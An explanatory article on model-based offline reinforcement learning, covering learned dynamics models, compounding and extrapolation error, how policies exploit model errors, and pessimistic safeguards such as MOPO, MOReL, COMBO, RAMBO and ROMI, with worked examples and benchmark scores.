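# Reward-consistent dynamics models in offline reinforcement learning

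## Learning a policy from recorded data and a learned simulator

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things and collecting a numerical reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must learn a good way of acting using only a fixed set of records of how some earlier controller acted and what happened next. One family of methods uses the records to build a simulator, then trains the program inside it. These simulators make errors in situations where the records contain little data. In *Reward-Consistent Dynamics Models Are Strongly Generalizable for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed using the same records to learn a score for how realistic each simulated step looks, then keeping the steps that score well. They call a simulator whose steps score highly a reward-consistent dynamics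 model.

### States, actions and returns

The simplest test problem that Luo and colleagues use, a refrigerator, is enough to fix the vocabulary. At each step a controller reads the temperature inside (the state, s) and sets the power of the compressor (the action, a). With the door shut, the next temperature is

T′ = T − a + 0.02 × (15 − T),

so the compressor pulls the temperature down while warmth leaks in from a room at 15 °C. Start at 3 °C with a power of 1.35, and the next reading is 1.89 °C. Those three numbers make up one transition, (s, a, s′), and an offline data set is a long list of them.

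A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The behaviour policy, which chose the actions in the log, sets the power to 0.2T + 0.75 plus random noise. The task reward at each step is the negative of the absolute difference between the temperature and a target of −1 °C, so a temperature of 3 °C gives a reward of −4. With the door shut, the behaviour policy settles at about −2 °C, one degree too cold, so a better policy exists. The problem is to find it from the log.

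Textbooks call this kind of problem a Markov decision process, which means that the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. The discounted return of a run adds up its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues set it to 0.99 on the larger tasks, so a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a particular policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected value over the starting states.

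### Why some fields have only records

An ordinary reinforcement learner would experiment with the compressor for a few thousand steps and spoil some milk. Few people would allow such experiments in a hospital ward. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) name healthcare and industrial automation as fields where a domain expert has to oversee exploratory actions and new policies, and they point out that autonomous driving and recommendation systems already have large historical logs. In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) add that a faithful simulator of a factory is usually unobtainable, and that factory operators tend to keep to cautious settings handed down from their predecessors. The resulting logs are small and repetitive.

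Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, including their faults. Offline reinforcement learning aims to improve on the recorded behaviour, and *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how this is possible. Suppose some recorded journeys run from A to B and others from B to C. A learner that joins the right parts of these journeys can travel from A to C, even though no recorded journey does.

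### Fitting the simulator

Joining halves works only where the log already holds the pieces. A dynamics model is meant to supply some of the missing ones. It is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ that takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution, Pθ(s′ | s, a), over next states. Researchers usually fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded next states as probable as possible. Over a data set D, the objective is

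maximise over θ: E₍s, a, s′₎ ∼ D [ log Pθ(s′ | s, a) ],

in words, the average log-probability that the network assigns to what really happened next. The formula contains no policy and no task reward, and it contains no state–action pair from outside D. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, make the last point precisely: the data determine the fitted model only on the pairs they contain. Elsewhere, many different models fit equally well.

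The distribution is usually a Gaussian, for which the network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate of the state. For one coordinate the log-probability is, up to a constant,

−½ [ (s′ − μ)² / σ² + log σ² ].

The first term penalises errors in the predicted mean, but less where σ is large. The second term penalises a large σ, so predicting a large σ everywhere does not minimise the loss. The refrigerator shows why the model needs to predict a spread. Its door is sometimes open, which quadruples the inflow of heat, but the controller observes only the temperature. From 3 °C with a power of 1.35, the next reading is 1.89 °C if the door is shut and 2.61 °C if it is open, so no single number is the right prediction.

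More data would not shrink that spread, because the variation is in the refrigerator itself. More data can reduce the uncertainty that comes from missing records, but a single network does not reliably reveal this uncertainty. It will output a mean and a narrow spread even for a state that nobody has ever recorded. The usual solution is an ensemble, which is several networks trained separately on the same data. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful but can differ where data are missing, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Ni and colleagues tried this on a game with two options, using records of only one. Their ensemble disagreed about ten times as much on the unrecorded option as on the recorded one.

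Luo and colleagues train seven networks and use five. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions another routine precaution, early stopping, which ends training before the networks start to memorise their data. Many papers assume that the formula for the task reward is known, as it is for the refrigerator. When it isn't known, the same networks can learn to predict the reward along with the next state.

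### The standard loop

Once the model is learned, the rest resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the trials are simulated. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) set out the procedure for a learner that could still gather new data, and offline methods adopted it without the data gathering. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) describes the common form as follows.

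1. Fit the ensemble to the recorded transitions.
2. Draw states at random from the records and, starting from each, run the current policy in the model for k steps. Such a run is a rollout, and k is the rollout horizon.
3. Store the imagined transitions in a buffer.
4. Train the policy and the value function on batches that mix recorded and imagined transitions in a chosen ratio. Then go back to step 2 with the improved policy.

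The rollouts in step 2 start from recorded states, whereas earlier methods often started each rollout where a real run would begin and had to simulate everything after that. Starting from recorded states lets even very short rollouts reach the middle and end of a task, because the real data already extend that far. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) notes that the data set therefore determines both where the model is accurate and where rollouts start. Longer rollouts can drift further from the recorded states, so short horizons were the norm. The default settings from which Luo and colleagues started had horizons of 1 or 5 steps.

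Step 4 trains two networks together. The critic estimates Q(s, a), and the actor is the policy itself. The usual algorithm is soft actor-critic, which also rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its choices. Leaving that extra term aside, the critic learns by the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)).

For a transition from the data, the critic's estimate at (s, a) moves towards the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state, where the current policy π chooses the next action. In the earlier refrigerator example, the reward at 3 °C is −4 and the next temperature is 1.89 °C. If the critic's current estimate at 1.89 °C is −100 and the discount factor is 0.99, the new target for 3 °C is −4 + 0.99 × (−100) = −103. The actor then shifts towards the actions with the highest critic estimates, and the two steps alternate.

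Correcting one estimate using another is called bootstrapping. It lets a learner update its estimates from each transition without waiting for the run to end, but an error in the estimate at s′ passes into the estimate at s, and from there into the estimates for earlier states.

In offline reinforcement learning, the recorded action in a critic update comes from the behaviour policy, but the next action comes from the new policy and may not appear in the log. The critic's value for that next action is then an untested estimate, and because the actor seeks high values, it favours actions whose values are overestimated. Model-free methods, which don't use a simulator, typically respond by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions or by lowering the value of unrecorded ones. A dynamics model instead makes it possible to try unrecorded actions in simulation and train on the predicted outcomes.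 This helps only to the extent that the simulator is accurate for those actions.

Reports differ on how well the plain loop works offline. Yu and colleagues found in *MOPO* (2020) that it performed surprisingly well compared with the model-free methods of the time. Sims and colleagues report that it does not work without modification. On one walking task, it performed poorly and the critic's estimates grew exponentially. Most later methods keep the loop and add some penalty for uncertainty. They are similar enough that *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can combine many of their contributions in a single framework.

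### The two benchmarks

Most comparisons between these methods use three simulated robots that move in a vertical plane: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Hopper, which has one leg; and Walker2d, which walks on two. Part of the reward is for distance covered. MuJoCo, a physics engine, simulates the robots, and the benchmark treats it as the real environment, so the dynamics model is a learned imitation of another simulator. Fu and colleagues defend this as a compromise because tests on physical systems are hard to standardise and share, and estimates of a policy's quality from logs alone are not yet reliable, whereas anyone can run a finished policy in MuJoCo and measure its return.

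Only the data on the three robots matter here. D4RL (Fu and colleagues) also covers mazes, robot hands, kitchens and traffic, and NeoRL (Qin and colleagues) also covers industrial control, share trading and the energy use of buildings. The table shows how each team produced its recordings of the three robots. The D4RL sizes are from the first release.

| Data set | Who acted | Size |
|---|---|---|
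| D4RL random | A policy with random initial weights | 1 million transitions |
| D4RL medium | A soft actor-critic policy whose training stopped early | 1 million transitions |
| D4RL medium-replay | Every policy on the way to the medium level | About 101,000 to 201,000 transitions, depending on the robot |
| D4RL medium-expert | A partly trained policy and an expert, in equal shares | 2 million transitions |
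| NeoRL low, medium, high | Policies with about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the expert's return | 99, 999 or 9,999 runs |

"Medium" means different things in D4RL and NeoRL, but the more important difference is how varied the data are. A D4RL medium-replay set includes the mistakes and recoveries from a whole course of training. For each NeoRL level, Qin and colleagues chose four policies with similar returns, recorded the training data with three of them and kept the fourth for test data. They added noise to the actions with a probability of 20 per cent. The recordings therefore stay close to a few similar ways of moving, as a cautious factory's logs would, and give a dynamics model little data on any other behaviour.

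Luo and colleagues use twelve D4RL data sets (four kinds for each robot) and nine from NeoRL, in the version with roughly 1,000 runs. This choice remains common, and *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) uses the same data sets. *Minari* (2026), a public library of such recordings, still lists 31 D4RL data sets.

Raw returns differ greatly from robot to robot, so both benchmarks rescale them. The normalised score is

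100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return),

which puts a policy of random actions at 0 and a reference expert, here a soft actor-critic policy trained with full access to the simulator, at 100. On NeoRL's HalfCheetah a random policy collects −298 and the expert 12,284. The medium policy collects 6,027 when it runs without noise, which gives (6,027 + 298) / (12,284 + 298), or a score of 50.3. With the noise that Qin and colleagues added for recording, it collects only 5,568, a score of 46.6. A learner that beats the average in its data may therefore still be worse than the controller already in service, and for this reason Qin and colleagues compare against the noiseless version.

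Scores can exceed 100 because the expert need not be optimal. The same score can also correspond to different returns in different benchmarks. On Walker2d, the expert's return is about 4,592 in D4RL and 5,143 in NeoRL.

A published score can also overstate a method's performance if its settings were tuned with access that an offline learner is supposed to lack. Fu and colleagues observe that earlier work did this by running candidate policies in the simulator, and they proposed tuning on separate tasks instead. Choosing a policy from the recorded data alone is hard. Qin and colleagues used a standard offline estimator to choose among hundreds of trained policies for Walker2d. On a scale from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, its first choice averaged 0.09, while a random pick would have averaged 0.43.

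## Why learned models mislead policies outside the data

A policy can score well in a learned simulator and badly in the real environment for several reasons that are easy to conflate as "model error". Extrapolation error is a wrong prediction for a state and action that the data do not cover. Compounding error occurs when errors grow along a rollout because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. Model exploitation occurs when a policy favours behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. Each can occur without the others. A single prediction can be wrong without a rollout, errors can compound without any policy training, and a policy can exploit small, one-step errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) finds the term "compounding error" in papers from the early 2010s, while "model exploitation" became a set phrase only after 2018.

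### Models that agree only on the data

Two models can fit a log equally well and still disagree outside it. Suppose a car's brake reduces its speed v by b metres per second at each step, so the next speed is v′ = v − b. The recorded driver always brakes by exactly half the current speed, so at 20 m/s the log shows a braking of 10 and a next speed of 10. The correct model, v′ = v − b, fits every record perfectly, but so does v′ = b, and the two have the same likelihood. If the driver releases the brake at 20 m/s, the correct model predicts that the car stays at 20 m/s, while the other predicts that it stops.

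Neither more records of the same driver nor a larger network would show which of the two models is right. Which one training produces then depends on things like the network's architecture and starting weights. If the driver's foot were slightly unsteady, a few records would fit only one of the models. This evidence is weaker when the recorded actions vary less, so narrow logs like those in NeoRL leave more cases where the data can't distinguish between models.

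No offline method avoids the problem entirely. Kidambi and colleagues construct environments in which any policy learned only from the logged data must perform worse than the best policy, by at least an amount proportional to how often the best policy visits state-action pairs missing from the data.

### How a small error grows

A model can also be slightly wrong everywhere. For example, the true system might multiply the state by 1.05 at each step while the model multiplies it by 1.06, with both starting from 1.

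| Steps | True state | Model's state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 2.65 | 3.21 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 11.47 | 18.42 | 6.95 |

Each single prediction is only about 1 per cent too high. The gap grows because every step inherits the previous one:

new gap = 1.05 × old gap + 0.01 × the model's current state.

At the fiftieth step, the model adds a new error of about 0.17. The rest of the 6.95 gap is error from earlier steps that the system's growth has multiplied.

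How much errors compound therefore depends on the system as well as the model. If the true factor is 0.95 and the model's is 0.96, the one-step error is again 0.01 at the start, but the gap never exceeds 0.084 and eventually shrinks. The refrigerator behaves like this because, with the door shut and the power fixed, only 98 per cent of a temperature difference remains after each step. A one-legged robot about to fall is closer to the first case.

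The example also leaves out extrapolation error, which makes the problem worse for learned models. After fifty steps the model's state is 18.42, but a log of real fifty-step runs from the same start contains no state above 11.47. The rollout has left the range of the data, so extrapolation error adds to the error already in the rollout.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how prediction error grows on HalfCheetah. They trained a seven-network ensemble on 100 recorded runs, started rollouts from held-out recorded states and compared the predicted states with the true ones. The average error rose from about 0.03 to about 0.14 over the first ten steps, less than the 0.3 it would have reached if each step had added 0.03. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed over those steps, although the error more than quadrupled.

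### Bounds on the error in value

A policy's training depends on predicted states only through the returns they imply, so theorists ask how far a model error can distort the value of a policy. The classic answer is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the reward function is known, and that at every state the model puts at most a fraction δ of the probability on the wrong next states. The error in any policy's value is then at most

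γδ / (1 − γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. It is 100 when γ is 0.99. The bound grows with the square of the horizon because the model can err at each of those steps, and each error can eliminate all of the remaining return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in a learned reward function matter less because their contribution grows only in proportion to the horizon.

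The square overstates the danger at long horizons. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof allows the model to misplace a fresh δ at every step, until it has misplaced more probability than exists. Their replacement is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a per-step model error δ of 0.01, the old bound on the value error is 99, which is nearly useless because no value can exceed 100. The new bound is just under 50, and Lobel and Parr prove that it is the tightest possible. Their example has two states that each lead back to themselves, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0. If a model wrongly predicts a 1 per cent chance of moving from the first state to the second, it puts the first state's value at about 50, when the true value is 100. A model that is 99 per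 cent right at every step can therefore miss half the value. If a planner then picks the best policy according to the model, that policy's real value can fall short of the optimum by up to twice the bound.

Both results assume a limit on the error at every state, which a log cannot supply. Supervised learning controls only the average error on recorded pairs. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, give a bound for that case. If rewards lie between −R and R, the gap between a policy's value in the real environment and in the model is at most

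√2 R √ε_m / (1 − γ)² + 2√2 R √ε_π / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_m is the model's average error on the data-collecting policy's state–action pairs, and ε_π is the largest difference, over all states, between the new policy's action distribution and the data-collecting policy's. Both use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. Training the model by maximum likelihood reduces ε_m.

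Fitting the model better does not reduce the policy term. With R at 1 and γ at 0.99, values lie between −100 and 100, so no error can exceed 200. The policy term alone passes 200 once ε_π exceeds 0.00005, even if the model is perfect on the data. If the new policy takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes, ε_π is infinite. The bound therefore gives no assurance about policies that depart noticeably from the recorded behaviour, which are the policies offline reinforcement learning is meant to find. However, a loose upper bound does not prove that a model will fail.

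Xu and colleagues prove that quadratic growth with the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case for policies that copy an expert by behavioural cloning. They do not prove this for the model term, and they derive a model term that grows only linearly for models trained adversarially.

### Optimisation selects errors

These bounds apply to any policy, but training favors policies that the model rates highly, which makes it likely to select actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a state has ten untried actions, all truly worth 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. A policy that takes the action with the highest estimate therefore appears to earn about 1.54 on average but actually earns 0. This overestimate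 grows with the number of untried actions, to about 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

The overestimate does harm only when a better action is available. Suppose there is an eleventh action, which the log covers well enough for the model to correctly value it at 1. In about 82 per cent of cases, the model values at least one of the ten untried actions above 1, so the policy chooses an untried action and receives 0 instead of 1.

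Real tasks have continuous actions and many steps, so the number of candidate behaviours is enormous, although neighbouring actions tend to share their errors and do not count as separate draws. The errors can also be large. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the model has one wall wrong, so that a route through the wall reaches the goal in three steps, while the real route takes seven. In the paper's experiments, models trained on 500 transitions predicted between 84 and 88 per cent of moves correctly, and a planner might find false shortcuts among the moves they got wrong.

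*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π has a higher return in the real environment but π′ has a higher return in the model. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a reversal exists whenever the model's ranking of policies differs from the real one, excluding cases where every policy has the same return. Reversals still exist when the comparison is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

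The theorem establishes only that a reversal exists. It may be tiny, and training may never come across it. The paper therefore also works out when large reversals are impossible. Suppose again that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the designer can tolerate reversals no larger than the maximum reward for one step. The longest safe effective horizon is then

1 + 1/√δ,

where δ is the largest fraction of probability that the model misplaces at any state and action. For a horizon of 100 steps, δ must be about one ten-thousandth or less.

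### Measured cases

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported the best-known measured case of a learned model misleading a policy in *World Models* (2018). In their task, taken from the video game Doom, a player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a random policy and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They then trained a recurrent network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They trained a small controller entirely inside this model, without gathering more data, and then ran it in the real game.

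The procedure was repeated at several settings of the temperature, which controls how random the model's predictions are. The table gives the average scores and their spread.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

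At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost the full 2,100 steps in the model but only 193 in the game. A random policy survives about 210 steps in the game, so the trained controller did no better than chance.

Two faults contributed to such failures. In early experiments, the controller exploited errors in the model by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber think access to the model's internal memory made this easier, but they did not score this exploitation separately. They attribute the result at a temperature of 0.10 to the model having so little randomness that its monsters never shot, whatever the controller did. A controller trained in that model had no errors to exploit and nothing to learn. The table is therefore firm evidence that a score in the model can be meaningless, but weaker evidence of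 how much the controller exploited the model's errors.

Kidambi and colleagues report a case closer to the benchmarks used for MOREC. They fitted a dynamics model to one million recorded steps of a partly trained policy, then improved a new policy inside the model with no safeguard. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the new policy's real return rose at first, then often fell quickly after a few hundred updates. They take this as a sign that the policy was over-exploiting the model, which fits the ten-action example, where more searching finds larger errors. At its peak, the policy's return often matched those of the best model-free methods of the time, but an offline learner cannot easily stop there, because finding the peak requires running the policy in the real environment.

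### What validation error leaves out

Modellers usually check a dynamics model on held-out data, which are records set aside before training. A low error on these records does not rule out any of the failures described so far. The held-out records come from the same behaviour policy, so both models of the car would score perfectly. Each test prediction starts from a true recorded state, so the model with the factor 1.06 is never more than about 1 per cent off. The score is also an average over recorded actions, whereas a trained policy picks particular unrecorded ones.

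A stricter test is to run the model for many steps along a recorded sequence of actions and compare its end point with the recorded one. This catches compounding error, and the results can differ greatly from those of a one-step test. On HalfCheetah, Kim and Sreenath found a correlation of only 0.58 between one-step error and rollout error, though they used one data set and were arguing for their own measure. Even this stricter test covers only the recorded actions, so it doesn't show what happens when a new policy chooses others.

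Even if a modeller could measure accuracy everywhere, the more accurate of two models could still produce the worse policy. Suppose two actions lead to states 10 and 9, and the reward equals the state reached. One model predicts 15 and 14, and the other predicts 9.4 and 9.5. The second model is far more accurate and, if both predict the same spread, has the higher likelihood. But it ranks the actions in the wrong order, so a policy that relies on it would choose the worse action, which the first model would avoid.

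Researchers call this problem objective mismatch. The model's training maximises likelihood while the policy's training maximises return, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) trace the term in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* to a 2020 paper by Lambert and others, who found that a model's accuracy often did not correlate with the returns of the policies it produced. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observe in *Mismatched No More* that a policy may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, but that large errors are harmless in states the policy never visits. The mismatch can also help, as in the Doom results, where raising the temperature from 1.00 to 1.15 made the predictions more random than the distribution the network had learned, and the average score in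 the real game rose from 868 to 1,092.

Accuracy still matters, since a perfect model would rank every policy correctly. But a network of limited size may be unable to fit a complicated environment everywhere, even with unlimited data, and likelihood favours accuracy in common situations over accuracy in those that decide between policies. Wei and colleagues add that, in principle, learning from single transitions loses nothing that the best policy needs, provided the learner tracks all its remaining uncertainty about the model. Doing so exactly is generally intractable. In offline work the model usually stays fixed after its initial training, so new data cannot correct the errors that a policy exploits, and designers have mostly put their safeguards into the policy's training.

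## Guarding against model error by pessimism

The usual safeguard is pessimism, which means treating a state or action as worse than the model predicts when the data contain little information about it. This gives the policy a reason to avoid regions where the model is likely to be wrong. In its original form, the approach changes only the rewards the policy receives inside the dynamics model, not the model itself. Two teams published versions of it in 2020, MOPO and MOReL.

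### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

MOPO keeps the standard loop and replaces the task reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how much the error costs.

The case for this formula begins with an exact equation. When a policy takes action a in state s, the model predicts one next state and the real environment may produce another. Let G(s, a) be the average difference in what the two are really worth, that is, in the return the policy would go on to collect from each in the real environment. *MOPO* proves that

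return in the model − real return = γ × (expected discounted sum of G along the policy's rollouts in the model).

Suppose the model predicts a next state worth 80, but the true next state is worth 70. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this error at the first step adds 9.9 to the overestimate. Subtracting at least γ|G| from the reward at every step, where G is the difference between the two values, therefore cancels the overestimate.

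Nobody can compute G, because it depends on the true values, but it can be bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no two states differ in value by more than 100, so G is at most 100 times the fraction of probability that the model misplaces. If u is an upper limit on that fraction and λ is 99, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return.

Maximising this bound leads to a guarantee. If training finds the best policy under the penalised reward, then for every other policy π,

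real return of the trained policy ≥ real return of π − 2λ ε(π),

where ε(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. For the behaviour policy, ε should be small, because the model learned from that policy's data. The trained policy should therefore do about as well as the behaviour policy or better. It should also come close to any better policy that stays where the model is accurate.

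With λ at 99, the theory penalises the policy by 0.99 per step, nearly the largest reward available, when the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability. The theory also requires an error estimate u that never understates the true error. The working algorithm has no such estimate. It instead uses the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts, and treats λ as a setting to tune. *MOPO* acknowledges that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, so the lower bound does not cover the algorithm used in practice.

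The predicted spread also includes randomness that no amount of data would remove. The refrigerator's door widens the spread even at temperatures that the log covers thoroughly, so MOPO would penalise those temperatures too.

On the medium-replay data for Hopper, the average score was 67.5 with the penalty and 49.8 with the plain loop, but the standard deviations across training runs were 25 and 30. *MOPO* reports weaker results on the medium data sets and suggests that the actions in them vary too little for a model to generalise well.

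### Stopping at the edge of the data

MOReL replaces the gradual penalty with a threshold. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks from different starting weights and, for each state-action pair, find the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds the threshold, the pair counts as unknown, and taking that action in that state moves the policy to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step.

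In the theory, κ is the size of the worst possible reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, HALT is worth −100, and no real state can be worth less. Replacing an unknown outcome with HALT can therefore only lower a policy's estimated return. Leaving aside errors about where runs start, the estimate can exceed the real return by at most

2γα / (1 − γ)²,

where α is the largest fraction of probability that the model misplaces on any known pair. If α is one ten-thousandth, that limit is about 2.

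The estimate can fall much further below the real return because MOReL sends a policy to HALT when it enters an unknown region, even if the policy would do well there. The extra underestimate can reach 200 × γᵀ, where T is the step at which the policy first takes an unknown action. That is about 73 for T = 100 and 1.3 for T = 500, so MOReL can penalize policies that leave the known region early much more than those that leave it late.

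A rollout in MOPO can pass through a few uncertain states, incur a penalty at each and return to familiar ones, whereas MOReL ends the rollout at the first uncertain state. *MOPO* presents this ability to return as a possible advantage of the gradual penalty. The early scores did not show this advantage. Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL over twelve D4RL data sets, against 36.6 for MOPO. However, the two methods also train their policies with different algorithms, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of MOReL's threshold.

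A better test compares MOReL with the same training run without HALT. Without HALT, the policies' real returns often collapsed after a few hundred updates. With it, the real return rose almost steadily, and the return in the model never substantially exceeded the real return. This is direct evidence that pessimism can prevent model exploitation.

### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Both methods need a number for the model's uncertainty, and *COMBO* (2021) argues that such numbers can be unreliable for deep networks. COMBO changes the critic's training instead. While the critic learns from the usual Bellman updates, it also minimises

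β × (average Q on imagined pairs − average Q on recorded pairs).

*COMBO* lowers the critic's estimates for state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model and raises them for pairs in the log. The two effects largely cancel for model-generated pairs that closely resemble logged ones. The estimates stay lower for model-generated pairs unlike any in the log, without anyone having to measure the model's uncertainty about them. *COMBO* proves that, under certain assumptions, the resulting policy safely improves on the behaviour policy. It leaves open how to choose the method's settings from logged data alone.

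In *RAMBO-RL* (2022), Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes put the pessimism into the model. They describe training as a game between the policy and the model, with the objective

max over π, min over P: λ V(π, P) − E₍s, a, s′₎ ∼ D [ log P(s′ | s, a) ],

where V(π, P) is the value of policy π in model P. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the model so that the policy does worse in it. The second term keeps the model's predictions accurate on the recorded transitions, so the adjustments mostly affect places the log does not cover.

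For example, the log of the car from the last section fits two brake formulas equally well. If the policy is rewarded for speed, the adversarial term favours the wrong formula, in which releasing the brake stops the car. The policy then has no reason to release the brake, although doing so would let the real car move.

Ni and colleagues describe these methods in a common form. A pessimistic learner considers every model that fits the data and chooses the policy whose lowest return across those models is highest. RAMBO explicitly searches for a bad model, while an uncertainty penalty is a softer version of this.

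### Penalising disagreement about value

An ensemble can disagree about things that don't matter. If its networks predict different positions for a robot's arm but the same fall, the policy's prospects are equally bad in each. Sun and colleagues designed MOBILE in 2023 to measure the disagreement that affects the return. For each network i, the method computes a separate Bellman estimate from that network's predicted next state, s′ᵢ, and subtracts the spread of these estimates from the critic's target:

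Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) − β × stdᵢ [ r + γ Q(s′ᵢ, π(s′ᵢ)) ].

Suppose three networks predict that a robot will stay upright, in a state the critic values at 80, and a fourth predicts a stumble that the critic values at 20. The standard deviation of the four values is then about 26. If all four states had the value 80, the penalty would be 0, even if the states were far apart. The penalty therefore depends on the quantity that the policy maximises. However, it can miss disagreement between the networks, because the critic is still learning and may give four very different states the same wrong value.

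### Recent versions

Work in 2025 and 2026 has shifted toward changing the model itself. *VIPO* (2025) keeps the penalties but trains the model both to fit the recorded next states and to reduce the gap between two value estimates, one learned directly from the log and one computed through the model. A prediction error therefore adds more to the training loss when it alters the expected return, which addresses part of the objective mismatch. An existing method such as MOPO or MOBILE then uses the trained ensemble.

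*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* criticizes RAMBO after rerunning it with five values of λ, and shows the results for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. At RAMBO's original setting of 0.0003, and also at 0.005, the critic's estimates showed no clear difference from those at λ = 0, which switches the adversary off. At 0.05 the estimates diverged to very negative values, and at 0.1 training collapsed. On this data set, the adversarial term therefore seems either to do very little or to ruin the policy. The paper was promoting a rival method, but the test is simple and others can repeat it.

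ROMI, a competing method, controls pessimism with a distance, ξ. For each recorded transition, it samples states within ξ of the recorded next state and finds the one with the lowest value under the critic. It then trains the model to predict a next state with about that value. Under one standard measure of the distance between models, this amounts to assuming the worst model within ξ of the fitted one.

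A model trained only to match values could predict states that have the right value but are physically nonsensical. ROMI therefore trains the model by maximum likelihood on the logged data, and a second network adjusts the weight of each transition to improve the value match. Without this weighting, prediction errors were larger and scores were lower on the two data sets tested. On the HalfCheetah data where RAMBO had been unstable, ROMI trained stably with ξ anywhere from 0.01 to 10, and larger values of ξ lowered the critic's estimates, as intended. The drawbacks are extra computation and the need to fix ξ before training.

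The table gives average normalised scores, calculated from the totals in the ROMI paper. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a model-free method that lowers the estimated value of actions that are not in the dataset.

| Method | D4RL, 12 data sets | NeoRL, 9 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| CQL (no model) | 59.1 | 51.8 |
| MOPO | 64.1 | 28.7 |
| RAMBO | 67.0 | 42.5 |
| MOBILE | 71.5 | 50.7 |
| ROMI | 79.5 | 52.5 |

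These runs lasted one million training steps, while MOBILE's published results used three million, so the comparison probably understates MOBILE. The results are less encouraging on NeoRL's narrow datasets, where the best pessimistic model beats a model-free method by less than one point and the other three do worse than the model-free method.

Kim and Sreenath shorten rollouts instead of adding a penalty. Their method, in-distribution imagination, compares the last few steps of a rollout with recorded stretches of the same length. An encoder network, trained to place neighbouring stretches of the same trajectory close together, turns each stretch into a vector. After every imagined step, the method measures the average distance from the new vector to the nearest recorded ones. If this distance exceeds a threshold taken from the recorded data, the method discards the step and ends the rollout.

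They tested this on medium data for the three robots, using 100 recorded runs per robot instead of 1,000. On HalfCheetah, the normalised score rose from about 67 without imagined data to about 88 with it, close to the 93 from the full log. The method kept between 55 and 70 per cent of the imagined transitions, and accepted rollouts averaged 6.2 steps on HalfCheetah, 4.8 on Hopper and 3.7 on Walker2d. It also beat fixed horizons and cut-offs based on ensemble uncertainty. But every version in the comparison used a policy-training method that excludes actions outside the recorded behaviour, so the experiment does not show what the cut-off would achieve alone.

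### What an ensemble cannot detect

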